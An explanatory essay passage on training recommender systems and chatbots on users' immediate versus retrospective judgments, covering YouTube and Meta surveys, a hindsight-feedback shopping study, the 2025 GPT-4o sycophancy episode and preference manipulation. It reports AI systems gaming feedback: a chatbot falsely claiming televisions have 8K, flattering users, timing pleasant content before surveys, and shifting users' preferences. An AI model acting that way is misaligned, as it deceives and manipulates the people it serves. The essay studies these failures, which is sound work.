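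The other two measures probably differ more because of scope than time. One covers events on three platforms, and the other covers life in general, which a modest change to desktop feeds influences much less. The experience index also measures more than feeling, since people can learn something useful from a post that upsets them. Most of its fall came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "a downer", or that the rankings needed more testing with users. The news ranking also reduced political hostility, so even an accurate measure of users' enjoyment would miss an effect that matters to other people.

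### Interruption, privacy and mild pleasure

Frequent questions can spoil the experience they are meant to measure. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which reporting feelings during an episode had little or no effect on how people evaluated it later. But those episodes were short and passive, such as film clips and medical procedures, and an unchanged evaluation afterwards doesn't prove that the moments were unchanged. A prompt may do more to spoil the experience of someone absorbed in a conversation or a novel.

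How often a platform has to interrupt people depends on what it wants to know. By the usual statistical conventions, it would need about 11,000 independent answers per ranking to detect a difference of 0.038 standard deviations between two rankings. A large platform could get those by asking a small fraction of its users once. Learning what makes each individual feel good would take far more questions. Facial expressions and bodily signals could replace some of them, but the platform would then be monitoring people's emotions continuously. Such a record would show when someone is lonely or low, which is valuable to advertisers and easy to misuse.

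A ranking system trained on the answers could learn to show something pleasant just before a question appears, without improving the rest of the session. Asking at random times that the system can't predict would make this harder. Training could also reward the system when unhappy users stop answering or leave, because their absence raises the average without making anyone feel better.

A more basic problem is that the lived sum rewards long stretches of mild pleasure. Three hours of videos at +1 add up to 180 point-minutes, while a 40-minute call with a friend at +4 adds up to 160. A system that counts only the time people spend with it will favour the videos. The remedy is to subtract what the person would have felt otherwise, $w(t)$:

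$$\int_0^T \big(u(t)-w(t)\big)\,dt.$$

If the alternative would have felt like +2 throughout, the videos leave the person 180 point-minutes worse off and the call leaves them 80 better off. A platform can't observe that alternative, but it could estimate it by randomly changing how much some people use the product and asking them how they feel throughout the day, including when the app is closed. This requires more intrusive measurement. Comparing against the alternative also makes the videos look best for people who have little else to enjoy. Unless the measurement continues for months, it will miss any effect the videos have on whether those people find something better.

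## Serving the judgment people make afterwards

By the next morning, the person who watched videos until eleven knows how tired they are and that the book is still unread. Asking them then, rather than while they are still watching, captures the consequences of the evening and what it displaced, which a platform can hardly observe itself.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, argue for designing recommender systems around judgments of this kind. They cite work in AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics suggesting that informed, deliberative and "perhaps retrospective" evaluations are better than immediate ones. They also note that many people say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect. They propose showing users a summary of what the system recommended over the past month and how they used it. After some time to reflect, users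 would rate how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals. Versions of this already exist in the technology industry, called "the regret test".

The "perhaps" is sensible, because a later judgment can still be uninformed. Someone who only vaguely remembers a month of evenings has little to deliberate about. The summary partly fixes this by stating how many hours the person watched, which people tend to forget.

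### Predicting what people would say

One answer a month is far too little information for choosing the next video, so platforms that want people's judgments ask a small share of users about individual items and predict how everyone else would answer.

Cristos Goodrow, then YouTube's vice-president of engineering, described the method in a 2021 post. He wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Engineers train a model on these ratings to predict how all other viewers would have answered. They hold back some ratings to test the predictions.

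Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos. In randomly chosen sessions, the app asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, then reduce each one to a yes or a no. They train a small model to predict a yes, mainly from the ranking system's existing predictions of the user's behaviour. This prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score, giving videos with a high value a modest boost and moving those with a low value down.

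The new model got 71.5% of answers right, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Since satisfaction and engagement rose together, the tests don't show what Meta would do if it had to choose between them.

The choice of question also matters. Users can be asked whether a video matches their interests or whether it was worth their time, which Facebook asked about posts in earlier surveys, according to Search Engine Journal. A football fan watching a football video at one in the morning can truthfully say that it matches their interests but wasn't worth their time. Researchers don't always make this distinction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, treats questionnaire answers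 as a direct reflection of users' "true satisfaction".

YouTube still uses surveys to separate satisfaction from time spent. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said in September 2026 that the company doesn't want to assume "all time is valuable" (PPC Land, *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*). He also said that the weight of each signal varies between people, and for the same person over time. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the surveys influence what people see.

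Both platforms ask about one video at a time. Someone could give four stars to each of forty clips and still regret the evening, because they regret watching so many. The monthly review would capture this, but it gives the system a single answer about perhaps a thousand recommendations and doesn't show which ones to change.

### Ratings given once the outcome is known

Chatbot advice has clearer consequences than a video does. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training works better when the rating comes after those consequences.

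Their main test is a shopping task. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,000 scores 0.8. Liang and colleagues call this score "true utility".

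Suppose the customer is considering the cheapest television that might be suitable, and believes with probability $b$ that it has 8K. The purchase then looks to be worth

$$b \times 1 + (1-b)\times(-1) = 2b-1.$$

A rating given at the end of the conversation depends on $b$, which the chatbot can raise just by saying that the television has 8K. If the user instead gives the rating after the television arrives, it depends on whether the television actually has 8K. If it doesn't, the purchase is worth −1 whatever the chatbot said.

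Letting real people make thousands of bad purchases would be expensive and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A large language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. In the hindsight version, the simulation then revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement, and the model judged which of two such interactions was better. In the immediate version, the model chose without learning the outcome. Each task used 10,000 of these comparisons for training, all made by the model.

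With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten of the shopping scenarios, and half of them used each chatbot. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

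| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, and might have released the one whose customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

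This is strong evidence for waiting until people know the facts, at least where a single fact determines whether they chose well. It doesn't show that people remember their feelings accurately, because the second rating came soon after the first and the only change was that buyers now knew what they had bought. The researchers also assigned the requirement, so buyers didn't have to work out what they wanted. By contrast, someone who regrets an evening of watching videos has no hidden feature to discover and has to decide how much the lost sleep matters.

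Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about them. That removes one incentive to deceive, but training could still favour advice whose bad consequences the simulation leaves out. For example, if the simulation covers a television's resolution but not its reliability, training could favour recommending one that breaks after a year.

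### What chatbot users approve of

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, so the episode does not show what the thumbs-up data did on its own. But the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it on that basis even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term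 satisfaction.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for regret in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers examined conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. They had a language model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when the potential for any of these harms was moderate or severe.

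Approval was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". This comparison is partly circular, because conversations were placed in this group partly on the basis of expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. It is also a comparison between different conversations, so it doesn't show the same people changing their minds. The sounder finding is that users did not rate the risky conversations lower as a group.

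One kind of harm didn't follow this pattern. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases seemed to have acted on them, still approved more often than average. Sharma and colleagues found that most of these users kept believing, for example, that a conspiracy was targeting them, even after losing money or relationships. The researchers found signs of such cases in only 0.048% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, but they are a serious problem for anyone relying on later judgment, because time alone doesn't correct a false belief. In the shopping study, by contrast, the experimenters told people the truth before asking again.

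YouTube has run into the same problem and doesn't let viewers' ratings settle it. Goodrow wrote that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend them.

### Better ratings for the same evening

Even an accurate later judgment might stop being accurate once a system has trained on it. The colonoscopy trial described earlier shows how. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), patients ranked the procedure among eight unpleasant experiences, with 8 as the worst. Those given the extra minute at the end ranked it 4.1 on average, against 4.6 for the others, despite the added discomfort. Their odds of returning for a repeat examination over the following years were 1.41 times as high. About half of all patients returned, so this is roughly the difference between 46% and 54%.

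A system rewarded for patients' ratings would learn to add the extra minute. This may even be good for patients, because a repeat colonoscopy can find cancer early. Bringing viewers back to a video feed has no comparable benefit, because they return only to watch more of the feed.

A feed could use the same trick just by changing the order of its clips. Ten clips, nine of which feel like +2 and one like +5, add up to 23 in any order. The peak-end rule predicts a remembered score of 3.5 if the best clip comes third and 5 if it comes last. A system that can guess when someone is about to leave could save its best clip until then and get a better rating for the same clips.

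How much it would gain is uncertain, because studies of sequence effects in software have had mixed results. In *Examining the Peak-End Effects of Subjective Experience* (2015), Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin asked people to set 25 on-screen sliders spread over five pages, and varied only how many sliders were on each page. Making both the worst page and the last page easier significantly changed which version people preferred, but making only one of them easier did not. Memories of mild experiences also tend to follow the plain average, which is 2.3 for the ten clips in any order. Still, a platform that tests changes on 10 million people can find and keep very small gains.

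The neglect of duration is probably the bigger weakness. If ratings follow the average, another hour at the same level won't lower them, so the system has no incentive to let people stop. A record of how long people spent would directly address this, as long as the ranking system doesn't decide what goes in it. If the platform tuned the summary to improve ratings, it would soon show mostly the best moments.

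### When the system changes the person who judges

A month of recommendations can also change what the user likes. If it does, the user's later review partly reflects the system's own influence, and the system can raise its rating by making the user easier to please as well as by doing better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for shifting people's preferences in ways they may not want.

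It is less clear whether recommender systems do this in practice. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists six simulations, including an earlier one by Carroll and colleagues, in which recommendations pushed users' preferences towards extremes. The review suggests the effect could be robust, since the simulations were built in different ways. But a simulated user changes only as the programmer specifies, and the review describes the evidence from real platforms as mixed.

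A change in preferences isn't necessarily bad, which makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose someone gives each of three possible years a score out of 10, once before living through it and once after.

| A year of | Rating beforehand | Rating afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual varied feed | 6 | 6 |
| Increasingly angry politics | 3 | 8 |
| Difficult music, introduced gradually | 3 | 8 |

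A system trained on the later rating will choose either of the last two, because their ratings are identical, though most people would call the angry politics manipulation and the music an education. Using the earlier rating avoids the politics but also loses the music. Carroll and colleagues found a more general form of this problem. They compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

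How much a system gains from changing its users also depends on how far ahead it plans. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reports that most recommenders in use rank items by the user's predicted immediate response. They therefore gain little from changing users deliberately, although they may do it by accident. Training a system on users' monthly reviews would reward it for planning over weeks. People can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, so later reviews cover more of the consequences but also give the system more time to influence the reviewer.

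One reply is to ask people at several times. If they approve of a feed while using it every day but regret it after a month away, the regret is a reason to distrust the approval. It also helps to ask people who have left, whom platforms rarely hear from. People often don't report regret even to a chatbot, because someone who followed bad advice may never reopen the conversation.

Showing people a record of the episode helps when their preferences have changed, as well as when they remember it poorly. A person who sees that their feed was one-tenth politics in January and two-thirds in June can consider whether they wanted that. But someone who has come to love angry politics may be satisfied with the same figures.

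The remaining option is for the designer to ask the earlier self about the process of change instead of its result. Someone who doesn't yet enjoy difficult music can still say that they would like to learn to, and few people would ask a feed to make them angrier. This handles the music case better than relying on the earlier self's rating, but it would rule out any change the person didn't think to ask for.

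For a single evening, the platform could ask the viewer at eight what would make the next few hours worthwhile, and at breakfast whether those hours had been worthwhile. If the answers conflict, the viewer may have changed their mind for good reasons, such as discovering a new interest. To find out whether the feed tends to change people's minds, the platform would have to show a random group of viewers a different ranking and ask them the same two questions.
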